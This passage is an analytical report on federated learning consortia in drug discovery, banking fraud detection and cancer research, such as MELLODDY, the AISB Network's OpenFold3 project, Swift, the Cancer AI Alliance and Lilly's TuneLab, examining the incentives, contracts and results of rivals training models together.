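Here x is the molecule's fingerprint, a list of numbers that records which chemical fragments it contains. The shared layers, with parameters θ, turn the fingerprint into a more useful list of numbers, the representation h. The company's private weights wₖₜ combine those numbers into one score, and f turns the score into a probability or a measurement. Training runs in the usual rounds, but each company updates its private layer itself and sends out only the changes to the shared layers.

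Suppose company A tests whether molecules harm the liver and company B tests whether the gut absorbs them, and both results depend partly on how well a molecule dissolves in fat. If the shared layers learn to recognise that property from A's data, B's predictions improve too, although B never sees A's results or learns which assay A ran. Training one network on several related tasks at once is called *multitask learning*.

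It is also a form of personalisation. The companies don't have to agree on what counts as toxic, and A's definition doesn't directly bias B's predictions. Partners with very different chemistry could still make each other's predictions somewhat worse, because they all adjust the same shared layers.

Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023) report in *MELLODDY* that the companies trained on more than 2.6 billion data points from over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. A table with every molecule in every assay would have about 840 billion entries, so the companies had measured roughly 0.3% of them and trained the model to predict the rest.

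All ten companies obtained better models overall than they had built alone, which is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to join. A company can gain overall even if the shared model does worse on some assays. Improvements were markedly larger for pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug) and for safety tests. The results also suggested that the models could make reliable predictions for a wider range of molecules.

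The average gain seems to have been small. *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易 (NetEase), says MELLODDY proved the method feasible but that people in the industry generally consider the improvement modest.

Adding data kept improving MELLODDY's models, but by less each time. When members have to divide a sum of money, diminishing returns can make a stable division impossible. MELLODDY's members shared a model, which they didn't have to divide.

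The project began with ten drug companies and reported gains for all ten. That is a good record for a coalition of rivals, but it doesn't show whether the companies would have paid for such gains themselves, because the grant covered part of the cost and the project had a fixed end. There was also no comparable group of companies without a grant.

Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, another MELLODDY member, have since joined projects in Apheris's industry-sponsored network. Apheris also runs a separate network for pharmacokinetics and toxicity, the areas where MELLODDY's gains were largest. According to Apheris's *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*, that network has more than a million measurements from 710 assays.

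### Too few public structures

The AISB Network's first project was about *co-folding* models, which predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with a ligand, a molecule that binds to it. Chemists use these structures to work out how to change a ligand so it binds better.

Most co-folding models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have determined by experiment. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the archive holds more than 240,000 structures, of which only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. Drug companies have collected many more in their own research, and NetEase cites industry estimates that their private structures may outnumber the whole public archive.

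AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's co-folding model, places more than 75% of ligands correctly on the public PoseBusters benchmark. Its accuracy falls on proteins and ligands unlike those in the public data, which are often the ones drug companies care about. In a test described by NetEase, researchers in Basel altered structures in ways that should have affected how the molecules bind, but the models' predictions hardly changed. This suggests that the models had partly memorised their training data.

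AlphaFold3 is also closed to commercial users. Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University led work on OpenFold3, an open reconstruction that companies may use to develop drugs, as Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains. Drug companies have funded open protein models partly to avoid depending on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. That gives them a reason to support OpenFold3, but not necessarily to train it together.

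The project started in March 2025 with data from AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson. In Apheris' launch announcement, *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025), AbbVie's John Karanicolas said the companies were "exploring the hypothesis" that their datasets would be highly complementary. AbbVie therefore joined before it knew whether its partner's data would help, a difficulty that Cui and colleagues acknowledged in their method for choosing partners.

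Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined the federated OpenFold3 initiative in October 2025 and gave their reasons in Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). Astex wanted models like OpenFold3 to reflect the problems that medicinal chemists face. Bristol Myers Squibb said the companies could make advances that no organisation could make alone, and Takeda said the model could transform how companies discover small-molecule drugs. These are the reasons the companies were willing to publish in a press release, and they don't cover rivals, costs or what each company would have done otherwise.

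### How the five companies trained the model

The companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, meaning they took the finished public model and trained it further on 20,167 private structures. If these are comparable to the 10,600 drug-containing structures in the public archive, they roughly triple the relevant data.

Before training, Apheris's chief executive, Robin Röhm, told Science News that each company would use about 4,000 to 8,000 structures. If all five companies had used the minimum of 4,000, they would have used 20,000 together, only 167 fewer than the actual total. So either the companies contributed almost equal amounts, or at least one contributed fewer than Röhm expected. Nearly equal contributions would fit practitioners' reports that coalition members tend to be similar in size.

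Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the companies aligned their data. They had stored their structures in different formats and prepared them in different ways. They agreed on a common format, which structures to include and a minimum quality. Each company then checked its own data, since nobody else was allowed to see it. NetEase calls this alignment the hardest part of the training.

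Each company's security staff also had to approve the software before installing it. A company whose computers, software and approvals were not all ready had to wait for the next training cycle.

This rule protected the other members from delays. Each company trained on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, 80 in total, for close to a month. After every ten training steps, each sent an update of about 2 gigabytes, and nobody could continue until all five updates had arrived. Apheris gives the example of one company that takes 24 seconds longer than the others in each round, which would delay everyone by more than three hours over 500 rounds.

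Apheris chose to make the faster companies wait for the slower ones, mainly so that all five would contribute equally and the model wouldn't be biased towards the data of whichever company trained fastest. As a result, any one company could delay the whole project.

Apheris says the project took less than ten weeks. On its network page it counts from the first training run, but in *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets* it counts from the signing of the contract. Neither count includes the negotiations. The launch was in March 2025 and the press reported the results in September 2026, so a company that joined at the start waited about 18 months for public figures on how much its partners' data had helped.

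### Accuracy and its baselines

The companies tested the new model, AISB-1-Fed, on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. They chose test structures from projects that were unlikely to appear in another company's training data. The test used two measures:

- An interface is high-quality if the distances between atoms where the protein and ligand meet are close to those in the real structure, with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1.
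- A *pose*, the position of the ligand in the protein, is correct if its atoms are within 2 ångströms of their true positions, using a root-mean-square average. Two ångströms is slightly longer than a typical bond between carbon atoms. A ligand with four atoms that are off by 1, 1, 2 and 3 ångströms has an average error of 1.94 and just passes.

The published figures use three different baselines:

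| Model | High-quality interfaces | Correct ligand poses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 Preview 2, the starting point | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the test | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| AISB-1-Fed | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Apheris reports the largest gains, 16.5 and 17.9 percentage points, over the starting model. AISB-1-Fed leads Boltz-2 by about 11 points for interfaces and 10 for poses, based on the scores NetEase gives. (Apheris's network page rounds both to 11 in one place and gives 11 and 10 in another.) NetEase describes the lead as "about 11%", but these are percentage points, and AISB-1-Fed got roughly 27% more interfaces right than Boltz-2.

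With 1,056 test structures, chance alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference. The model also improved at predicting interfaces between proteins, a task nobody had tuned it for. On 443 complexes with several proteins, it predicted 62.6% of the interfaces well, compared with about 40% for public models.

The model could have improved on its starting version because it had seen newer public structures, because each company had added its own private ones, or because each had gained from its partners' structures. To test the first explanation, the researchers trained a control model only on public structures up to November 2025. NetEase reports that the control did clearly worse than AISB-1-Fed, so the private data made a difference.

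A company deciding whether to join needs to know how much its partners' data adds, because it can use its own data without joining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newer public data raises the share of high-quality interfaces from 35.6% to 38%, and that the company's own data raises it further to 46%. The coalition then adds only 6.1 points of the 16.5-point headline gain.

Apheris reports that AISB-1-Fed beat every model tuned on one partner's data alone. This is the most direct evidence that the coalition was worthwhile, but it does not show how large the margin was. The result is also an average over all five companies' structures, so it does not show that each company gained. For example, a model tuned by Takeda might do best on Takeda's proteins and poorly on everyone else's. If the test structures were evenly divided, each company would have about 211, and its score would have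 a sampling error of more than 3 points, enough to hide a small gain or loss.

A company can also tune a model alone at low cost. Apheris fine-tuned OpenFold3 on ten structures of one human protein in 20 hours on a single chip, for less than $100 of computing. The model then did better on 17 other structures that were not used in the tuning. This was an easy test because all the structures were of the same protein. A company that works intensively on a few proteins may get much of what it needs this way, but one looking for new proteins would probably gain more from partners. Apheris, which sells software for tuning models, advises that most organisations need both a broad model and specialised ones.

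NetEase also quotes Gabriele Corso, chief executive of the company behind Boltz-2, who saw clear improvements when Boltz tuned models on drug companies' private data. His experience supports the claim that private structures help, but it isn't evidence that a rival's structures help more than a company's own.

The project's participants produced all these scores on structures that outsiders can't see, so other researchers can read the scores but can't repeat the test. Before training ended, Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that the model's performance would be public. AISB-1-Fed has no published results on public benchmarks or against the newest models, so although it outscored Boltz-2, it may not outscore the best model a company could get today.

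The network's results are also hard to compare with MELLODDY's. NetEase attributes the network's larger improvement to a better starting model, more mature engineering and better federated algorithms. But the two projects trained models to predict different things, and MELLODDY's members compared the shared model with their own models, while Apheris, in its most prominent figures, compares the network's model with public ones.

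### The terms as incentives

Four terms of the AISB Network affect a company's decision to join. Members choose their projects one at a time. Only the members that take part in a project receive its model, and they own the model's weights. A coordinator that develops no drugs runs the project.

Companies choose projects one at a time, so a company can contribute structures now and decide later whether to contribute anything else. This makes each project, rather than the network, a coalition in the game-theory sense. A company can sit out a project without leaving the network, and the others don't have to find a project that suits all nine members.

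Restricting the model to participants prevents the simplest kind of free-riding. OpenFold3 is open to everyone, so any company can benefit from improvements to it without helping, but AISB-1-Fed goes only to the five companies that trained it. Each of them also contributed several thousand structures, so the arrangement works much like the minimum-contribution rule in the models where data is costly.

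Within the group, though, all participants receive the model, so a company that contributes slightly better structures doesn't get a better model in return. A company could also hold back its most valuable structures and tune the finished model on them later, which Apheris's software makes easy. Its partners would have had difficulty noticing, because each company checked its own data. Apheris says the structures came from active drug programmes, which suggests the companies contributed more than old and worthless data, but this doesn't show what they held back.

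The contract separates what each company brought to the project from what the project produced, and the participants own the resulting weights. Owning the weights protects them from the coordinator, Apheris, which could otherwise sell the model to their rivals or charge more for it once they had come to depend on it. It also makes it easier for a company to leave. A company that doesn't join the next project still has the model from the last one, so the others can punish it only by keeping it out of future projects.

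The coordinator's neutrality matters because the coordinator handles updates from all the members. Apheris says it has no drug programmes and so doesn't compete with the members. It also plans the projects, arranges the contracts and approvals, and helps the companies agree on the science. A drug company in that role would learn a good deal about its rivals' plans.

Apheris is neutral between drug companies, but it has a stake in the outcome because more members and better results help it sell its software. In October 2026 it launched Foundry, a software product that members of its networks can use to adapt the models they trained together, and that other companies can use without joining a network. Apheris's commercial interest is one reason to treat its figures with some caution.

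The companies also wanted assurance that the finished model wouldn't reveal their structures to one another. The researchers tried to reconstruct training data from the model and to tell whether a given structure had been in the training set. NetEase reports that they found no leak an attacker could exploit. They added that an attacker would need a compound's complete experimental structure to confirm that it had been in the training data, and would then learn little new. A drug company could still find it useful, though, to confirm that a rival had worked on that compound. Each company can also set rules for which computations may run on its data.

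In the market models of rivalry, sharing is more attractive when the task is hard. Co-folding is hard, since even AISB-1-Fed misplaced more than half of the ligands in the test. The companies may also work on different diseases, which would make them compete less with each other, but they haven't said how much this mattered.

### Who stayed for the second project

The network's second project, AISB Bind, trains a model to predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. Chemists want to use such predictions to find promising molecules in large collections and then improve them. By late September 2026, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson had agreed to take part.

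| Company | First project (structures) | Second project (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| AbbVie | From March 2025 | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson | From March 2025 | Yes |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | From October 2025 | Yes |
| Astex | From October 2025 | Not a founding partner |
| Takeda | From October 2025 | Not a founding partner |
| AstraZeneca | No | Yes |

Three of the five companies chose to train together again after testing the first model on their own structures. By then they knew how well it performed and how much work it had taken, so their decision is stronger evidence of the coalition's value than the statements they made when they joined. But they are only three companies, and they had already done part of the work by installing and approving the software. Apheris also expects later training cycles to need less coordination.

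Astex and Takeda are not among the four founding partners of the second project, and neither has given a public reason. Their absence doesn't show that they were disappointed. As well as structures, the project needs measurements of how strongly molecules bind and results from high-throughput screening, in which robots test huge numbers of molecules. The four founding partners contribute all three kinds of data between them. Either company could still join later, as three companies did in the first project.

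Companies that join the network do not always take part in training. An early consortium page, Apheris' *Powering the AI Structural Biology Consortium to Help Accelerate Drug Discovery*, named AbbVie, Boehringer Ingelheim, Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi as members. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, also named Sanofi, along with AstraZeneca. Only AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson contributed data when the first project began, and neither Boehringer Ingelheim nor Sanofi appears among the companies in either project. Three of the network's nine current members have not yet taken part in a project.

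MELLODDY and the AISB Network show that rival drug companies can train models together under certain terms. But companies that decline the terms and consortia that collapse before training rarely leave a public record, so these two cases can't show how often companies refuse the same terms, or which term made joint training possible.

Public data may also weaken the case for joining a coalition. In June 2025 the British government launched OpenBind, which aims to produce more than 500,000 protein-ligand structures within five years and publish them all. It released its first data and first model in August 2026. By comparison, the AISB Network's first project used about 20,000 private structures. If OpenBind reaches its goal, a drug company will have far more public data to train on by itself, and partners' structures will be useful only if they add something the public ones lack.

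## Consortia of banks and hospitals, and a company-run data exchange

In the AISB Network, rival drug companies contribute similar data and receive the same model. Three other arrangements have different incentives. The banks that work with Swift all lose money to the same criminals. Four US cancer centres train models together, and technology companies cover much of the cost. Through TuneLab, the drug company Eli Lilly offers small biotechnology companies models trained on its own data, on terms that Lilly sets.

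### Swift's experiments with 13 banks

Swift is a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 banks and other institutions. Its members own it, so no single bank controls the coordinator.

Criminals often move stolen money through several banks. Suppose a customer of bank A pays a scammer, whose account at bank B passes the money to bank C within minutes. Bank A sees a payment to a new recipient, and bank B sees an account that receives and sends money. Neither is unusual. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, argue that systems based on one institution's data struggle to detect schemes that span several banks and countries.

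The original plan was to test a prototype on synthetic data with 12 institutions in the first half of 2025, according to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*. Thirteen took part, and Swift (2025) named three of them (ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo) when it published the results that September.

The banks tested two methods. The first let them check intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time, without revealing the underlying data. In the example, B could learn that A already suspected the scammer's account. The second used federated learning to train a model that finds unusual transactions. A bank that has never seen a particular scam can then recognise it, because another bank's data contained examples. Federated training would not by itself connect the payments at A, B and C, since each bank still trains only on its own part of the chain.

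The federated model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. But all ten million transactions were artificial, and Swift did not publish the detection rates behind the comparison. If 10,000 of the transactions were fraudulent, the result could mean catching 4,000 frauds instead of 2,000, or 9,000 instead of 4,500. False alarms matter too, since a model that wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments would produce about 100,000 of them in a test of this size.

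Artificial data also makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. Whoever generates the transactions decides how much the banks' frauds resemble each other. If every bank sees a different sample of the same scams, joint training is bound to help. Real banks' customers and scams may differ more, or a large bank may already have seen most of the scams.

The banks also did not have to risk any customer records or business secrets, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether they would join a federation that used real data. Swift intended to recruit more participants and then run a second phase with real transactions, so the published results are evidence only of a working prototype.

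### Why rival banks might fight fraud together

In the market models of rivalry, a bank loses profit when a competitor's model improves. This fits credit scoring well, because a bank with a better credit model can win the safest borrowers and leave its rivals with the riskier ones.

Better fraud detection at one bank doesn't take honest customers from the others. If bank B gets better at spotting scammers' accounts, it can freeze money stolen from bank A's customers, so A also gains from B's better model. Swift puts the industry's losses from financial crime at $485 billion in 2023. BNY's Isabel Schmidt described the project as bringing competing organisations together "behind a greater good".

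A bank may even be worse off if it stays out. As the members get better at stopping fraud, criminals may move to banks outside the group. A basic hedonic game omits this effect.

The same effect could tempt members to keep the group small, so that criminals have somewhere else to go. But a weak bank outside the group can still receive money stolen from the members' customers, which gives the members a reason to let it in. Members also remain rivals to some extent, because a bank with lower fraud losses can afford to charge lower fees. Swift has its own commercial interest, since it already sells a fraud-detection service to small and medium-sized institutions.

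### The Cancer AI Alliance

Fred Hutch Cancer Center in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore founded the Cancer AI Alliance in October 2024. Fred Hutch led the effort and became the coordinating centre, so the coordinator is also a member with its own data and research projects.

Technology companies provide most of the known funding. Fred Hutch's *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries, transform care* (2024) reports more than $40 million in initial support from AWS, Deloitte, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the consultancy Slalom. By October 2025, the Cancer AI Alliance reported $65 million in money and technical support, and its supporters also included Google and the non-profit research institute Ai2. Several of the companies sell the cloud computing or chips that such projects need, which gives them a commercial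 reason to help.

The alliance launched its training platform that month, with de-identified records of more than a million patients and eight pilot projects. In one, Clemens Grassberger of Fred Hutch wants to predict which patients need early radiation because their cancer has spread to the bones. Up to half of all patients with metastatic cancer develop bone tumours, which is too many to treat everyone early. Grassberger first chooses a model design using Fred Hutch's data. The participating centres then train the model together, each on about 70% of its own records, and researchers test it on the remaining 30%, according to Fred Hutch (2026).

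Each centre gets a copy of the updated model, as Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025) explains. It can also use the platform's computing power and its partners' data for its own research questions. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)*, each centre has two of the eight pilots. A centre that took part in all of them would help with its partners' six pilots and get help with its own two. The centres don't pay each other in such an exchange, and one that refused to help could expect its partners to refuse in return, much as in the repeated games.

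Membership also reduces paperwork. Jeff Leek, the alliance's scientific director, said that each joint study used to need its own data-sharing protocol and transfer agreement between the centres involved. A common legal structure becomes more valuable as the alliance grows, because the number of possible pairs of centres rises faster than the number of members. Four centres form six pairs, but the 57 comprehensive cancer centres that the US had in 2024 would form 1,596 if they all joined, as Leek hopes they eventually will. Each project still needs approval from an ethics board.

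Leek told Becker's Hospital Review (*Cancer centers, Big Tech unite in AI push honored by Time*) that the organisations sometimes compete but had put their competition behind them. That was probably easier because the four centres are in different cities, so they compete less for patients than for grants and staff. Adding a second hospital from New York or Boston would be a harder test, because it would compete more directly with an existing member for patients.

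### Who gets in, and who gets the models

The founding announcement did not include criteria for new members, which a committee of representatives from the cancer centres was to set. In October 2025 the alliance planned to add participants over the following year, and Leek said other cancer centres and health systems had asked to join. In April 2026 The ASCO Post's *AI As Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care* still reported four members, with plans to expand. The slow growth could reflect strict criteria, a lack of capacity or second thoughts among the applicants.

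Hospitals may benefit from the alliance without joining it. Dana-Farber's Eliezer Van Allen said the alliance was excited to share its models with research centres across the country, whereas the AISB Network gives its models only to the companies that trained them. Sharing more widely suits a non-profit that wants to help patients everywhere, but it gives outside hospitals less reason to contribute data. They would still miss the chance to choose the research questions and have the model trained on their own patients.

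The pilots have yet to show how much the centres gain from training together. At a conference in October 2025, the alliance used data from all four centres to produce a survival curve for two lung-cancer drugs. This showed that the centres' systems could work together, but a survival curve is a statistical summary and doesn't measure whether joint training improves predictions. In March 2026, Fred Hutch gave no accuracy figures for the pilots, and Grassberger hoped to have a model running within a few months.

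### What a large hospital gains

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) describes the EXAM study, which applied federated learning to data from Covid patients at 20 hospitals. The study is an early example of hospitals using the method on an urgent shared problem over which they had little reason to compete.

A newer study breaks down the gain by hospital size. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals, or about 810 per hospital. They compared federated models with models trained at each hospital alone:

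| Type of model | Average gain in AUC, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.2 |
| Small neural network | 6.0 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 5.3 |

Logistic regression has few parameters, so a hospital's own records may be enough to fit it. The more flexible models gained much more on average, but the substantial and statistically significant gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. This fits the model-sharing game, where members with little data have the most to gain from partners, so an average gain of six points may be a poor guide for a large hospital deciding whether to join.

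The Cancer AI Alliance's members have an average of more than 250,000 patients each, but they can still gain from the coalition when they study a rare disease, because the benefit depends on how many patients each centre has with that disease. A cancer that affects one patient in 10,000 would give each centre about 25 cases and the alliance about 100.

The same can be true of common treatments. Van Allen said single centres' datasets had been too small and unrepresentative to explain why some patients respond to immunotherapy and others don't. One of Dana-Farber's pilots is on this question.

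The alliance's privacy rules limit what it can do with very rare cases. Brian Bot, who directs the coordinating centre, told TechTarget in *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research* that the platform will not return an answer that covers fewer than five patients. More members would help here too, because fewer patient groups would fall below the limit.

### TuneLab's bargain

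Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025. Some of its models predict properties such as how well a molecule dissolves, how quickly the liver breaks it down and whether it might disturb the heart's rhythm, and others assess antibodies. Lilly estimates that the data behind the first models cost it more than $1 billion (Eli Lilly, *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access*, 2025). The data covers hundreds of thousands of molecules, far more than a small company could test.

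Biotechnology companies can use the models if they help to improve them. Revvity Signals, a supplier of laboratory software, gives the terms for companies that join through it in *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026). A company that works on small molecules must contribute at least 1,000 measurements a year, for instance five on each of 200 molecules. One that works on antibodies must contribute at least one type of measurement for 125 antibody sequences.

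This is a minimum-contribution rule like the one in the models where data is costly, but the minimum is low and old data counts towards it. A company with suitable measurements from past projects could meet the minimum at almost no extra cost. The published terms include no reward for contributing more, so a company has little reason to do so unless its data makes the model more useful for its own molecules. Like the AISB Network's members, it could also hold back its most valuable data.

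Lilly funds and leads the programme, approves each applicant and signs an agreement with each participant. Outside companies chosen by Lilly combine the updates, check the new model and send it back to the participants. According to Tamarind Bio, which runs the prediction part of the newer TuneLab 2.0, Rhino Federated Computing operates the federated learning.

This division of labour keeps participants' updates away from Lilly, which develops drugs and could be a competitor. Finished models can still leak information about their training data, although Revvity Signals calls it impossible for Lilly or any other organisation to learn about that data from the updated models. Lilly also learns who has applied and how they run their experiments, since participants must share their laboratory protocols. Under the April 2026 terms from Revvity Signals, Lilly would compare these protocols with its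 own and decide whether the data was compatible. MELLODDY's members, by contrast, could keep their assays private.

The public sources name few participants. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) lists Circle Pharma and insitro among the first. In January 2026, Benchling, another laboratory software company, announced that it would extend TuneLab to its more than 1,300 biotechnology customers (Benchling, 2026). That figure is the size of the potential market, not the number of companies that have accepted the terms.

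### One dominant contributor

Suppose Lilly's data covers 300,000 molecules and 50 small companies add 200 each. Together the small companies contribute about 3% of the total, and each contributes less than 0.07%. If the coordinator weights each company by how much data it has, one small company joining or leaving would hardly change the model.

As in the model-sharing game, a small company can gain a great deal from such a partner, but the model will be biased towards the kinds of molecule Lilly has studied. A company with unusual chemistry would need to check the predictions against its own experiments. Its data could also help Lilly most, by covering molecules missing from Lilly's records.

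Lilly's position resembles that of hospital A in the earlier example of dividing money, where B and C could earn nothing without A. Giving A all 100 would be core-stable, since B and C had no better alternative. TuneLab's participants are not quite as dependent, because they can train their own models or use public ones. But if they left together, they would lose access to Lilly's data and have only their own small datasets to combine. In a coalition of equals such as the AISB Network, two or three members could leave and still have a useful share of the data, so the others have to offer them terms that suit them.

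One dominant contributor can therefore make a coalition easier to hold together but also less equal. Lilly does not need to negotiate a common plan with 50 companies, and it can replace one that leaves. The participants have little influence over how the models develop or what the terms will be next year.

Lilly may also gain in ways that have little to do with accuracy. TuneLab belongs to a group of services through which Lilly invests in young companies and rents them laboratories, so it may help Lilly find partners. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* suggests that widespread use could make Lilly's models a standard for judging early drug candidates, and that biotechnology companies could become more dependent on Lilly. At launch, Lilly, which runs the programme, forecast that more than 90% of participants would benefit.

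### Paying, owning and leaving

| | Swift's experiments | Cancer AI Alliance | TuneLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates | Swift, which its members own | Fred Hutch, a member | Outside companies chosen by Lilly |
| Who pays | Not stated | Technology companies; the centres' own spending is not stated | Lilly, with Revvity Signals for its own customers |
| Who admits members | Not stated | A committee of cancer centres sets the criteria | Lilly |
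| What members receive | Results of a trial on artificial data | Copies of the models, computing power and help with their own projects | Predictions from the models |

Only TuneLab's public terms include a price for participants. Companies that join through Revvity Signals must already be its customers. They get additional software free for one year and a starter pack of tokens for predictions, and can buy more tokens when these run out. Drug Discovery News described TuneLab as free, so the cost may depend on how a company joins and how much it uses the models.

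None of the three organisers states in its public material who owns the jointly trained model, whether a member can leave at will, or what happens to a former member's contribution, though the contracts may well cover these points. Drug Discovery News reported that TuneLab has "no intellectual property requirements", but this does not settle who owns the improved models. In the AISB Network, the participants own the weights.

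The contracts matter because a member can't easily take back what it has contributed. If a cancer centre leaves after ten rounds of training, it can stop sending updates immediately, but its earlier updates have already influenced everyone else's, so its partners can't simply subtract its contribution from the model. To remove that contribution completely, they would have to retrain the model from scratch without the centre.

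A member that threatens to leave a federation can withhold only its future data. The remaining members could keep a model that still benefits from the departed member's records, at least until the model goes out of date. This strengthens their position, unless the contract requires them to delete or retrain the model. The theory of core stability instead assumes that a group that leaves takes its whole contribution with it, so the others have only what they can achieve alone.

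Whether a member leaves also depends on what it would keep. A cancer centre receives copies of the models during training and could go on using one if its contract allows. TuneLab's participants run the models in a supplier's cloud environment, so they could lose access when they leave. A company that had built its research around the predictions might then stay to avoid the disruption, even if it had come to dislike the terms.

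Like the AISB Network, other federations let members skip individual projects. In Canada, researchers need each hospital's approval to use its data through a federated platform, according to Digital Health and Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*. A hospital can therefore refuse one study and join the next. Memorial Sloan Kettering expects to remain free to work with other partners while in the Cancer AI Alliance, so it can compare the alliance with alternatives without leaving.

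## What practitioners say in interviews

Most consortium contracts are private, and press releases leave out what the members argued about. Interviews with people who have worked on such projects can fill some of the gap. The most detailed are by Kuo and colleagues, who spoke by video with 21 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Four worked for organisations that own data, ten for platforms (companies or groups that supply the software and often help to coordinate), and seven were researchers. Nine worked on healthcare and three on finance. Eleven described systems already in use, and the rest had experience only of earlier stages.

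The interviewers started from a list of questions and adapted it to each person. They compared the answers with the abstracts of the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers mostly dealt with technical problems such as communication overhead and data heterogeneity, while the practitioners talked more about law, a lack of awareness of the method and what platforms should do.

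The comparison probably exaggerates this gap, because the way Kuo and colleagues chose which challenges to compare makes some contrast almost inevitable. They picked 12 challenges by taking, from each of six areas, the one that came up most often in the abstracts and the one that came up most often in the interviews.

### Partners of similar size

Data owners wanted every member to benefit equally, or at least fairly. But a member with little or poor data often gains the most from a shared model, and larger members may consider this unfair even if their own models also improve. Kuo and colleagues found that coalitions therefore tend to form among organisations of similar size. These coalitions typically require roughly equal contributions and give every member the same model.

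Accuracy alone doesn't explain this preference. In the model-sharing game, a hospital with very few records is an acceptable partner for a hospital of any size. Objecting to such a partner makes more sense if the members are rivals, or if managers compare their gains with other members' gains. Very few interviewees worried that differences between members' data would make the model worse. One platform representative said that users were more concerned about how much data the others had than about which data they had.

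Requiring members to contribute equally also avoids the problem of valuing their data. If their datasets are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives every member the same share, so nobody needs to calculate it. But a rule that counts only the number of scans gives one hospital's rare cases the same weight as another's routine ones.

Neither data owners nor platforms actively consider contribution estimates or incentive mechanisms. Kuo and colleagues heard of one real project that used contribution estimates, which academic researchers calculated on a system separate from the members' network. Members with particular concerns negotiate them case by case. One platform representative thought members should first ask what everyone could gain, and only then whether they needed to balance the gains so finely. A researcher suspected that a clear interface would persuade decision-makers more than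 a sophisticated algorithm would.

Requiring equal contributions can exclude organisations that have less data to supply. A small hospital, for example, may have to stay out, although it would probably gain the most from joining.

### Contracts and coordinators

Kuo and colleagues report that all 21 interviewees said their projects relied on established relationships and legal contracts. The contracts cover the training procedure, the data that members must supply, access to the model and penalties for breaking the agreement. Some interviewees may have been drawing on second-hand knowledge, since four of them did basic machine-learning research with no particular application. Some may also have been prompted to discuss contracts, which were mentioned in the interviewers' question lists for data owners and platforms.

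A contract gives members a legal way to retaliate if one of them sends false updates, though it can't prevent this. A financial penalty still works in the final round, unlike the threat of lost cooperation in the repeated-game models. But the other members must prove the breach, which is difficult if a hospital has quietly withheld its most valuable records.

Some platforms rely on assurances such as accreditation and governance instead of the privacy technologies that researchers have developed. One representative said that these assurances helped to convince members, and that their collaborations did not need further privacy technology. Two others were working on homomorphic encryption but considered it too computationally demanding for training models. Huang and colleagues had expected organisations to prefer encryption.

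Every deployment had one trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium, though platforms sometimes shared the work. The coordinator brought in members, arranged contracts, combined the model updates and monitored the system. An interviewee in finance said that outside organisations did not want to talk to each other and would deal only with the interviewee's organisation. Relying on one coordinator is convenient, but the project may stop if the coordinator fails or withdraws.

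Research papers on competitors often assume a different arrangement. Müller and Bodendorf (2023), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Enterprise Networks With Cooperative and Competing Actors*, reviewed 14 papers that apply federated learning to particular uses. They consider it impractical for one competitor to run the server, because that competitor would control the training and see everyone else's updates. In the papers, members instead exchange updates directly or bring in a neutral third party. Both accounts could be right if the leading members in Kuo and colleagues' deployments seldom competed directly with the other members.

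In larger consortia, an inner circle makes the decisions, typically the organisations with the most technical skill or the largest investment. A platform representative said the outer members were happy to take part because they saw the benefits. If the inner circle also controls admissions, it could accept a newcomer that improves the inner members' models but makes the outer members' models worse.

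Even a leading organisation needs the consent of the others' legal teams. A disagreement inside one hospital can therefore hold up the whole coalition.

### Where interests conflict less

Kuo and colleagues' interviewees suggested three situations in which incentives should be less of a problem.

Two researchers suggested partnerships between companies of similar size. One thought two small competitors might work together against a larger one. If both improve by the same amount, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both may win customers from the larger company. The other expected two big banks to go first in finance, because a small company has too little data and influence to persuade everyone involved.

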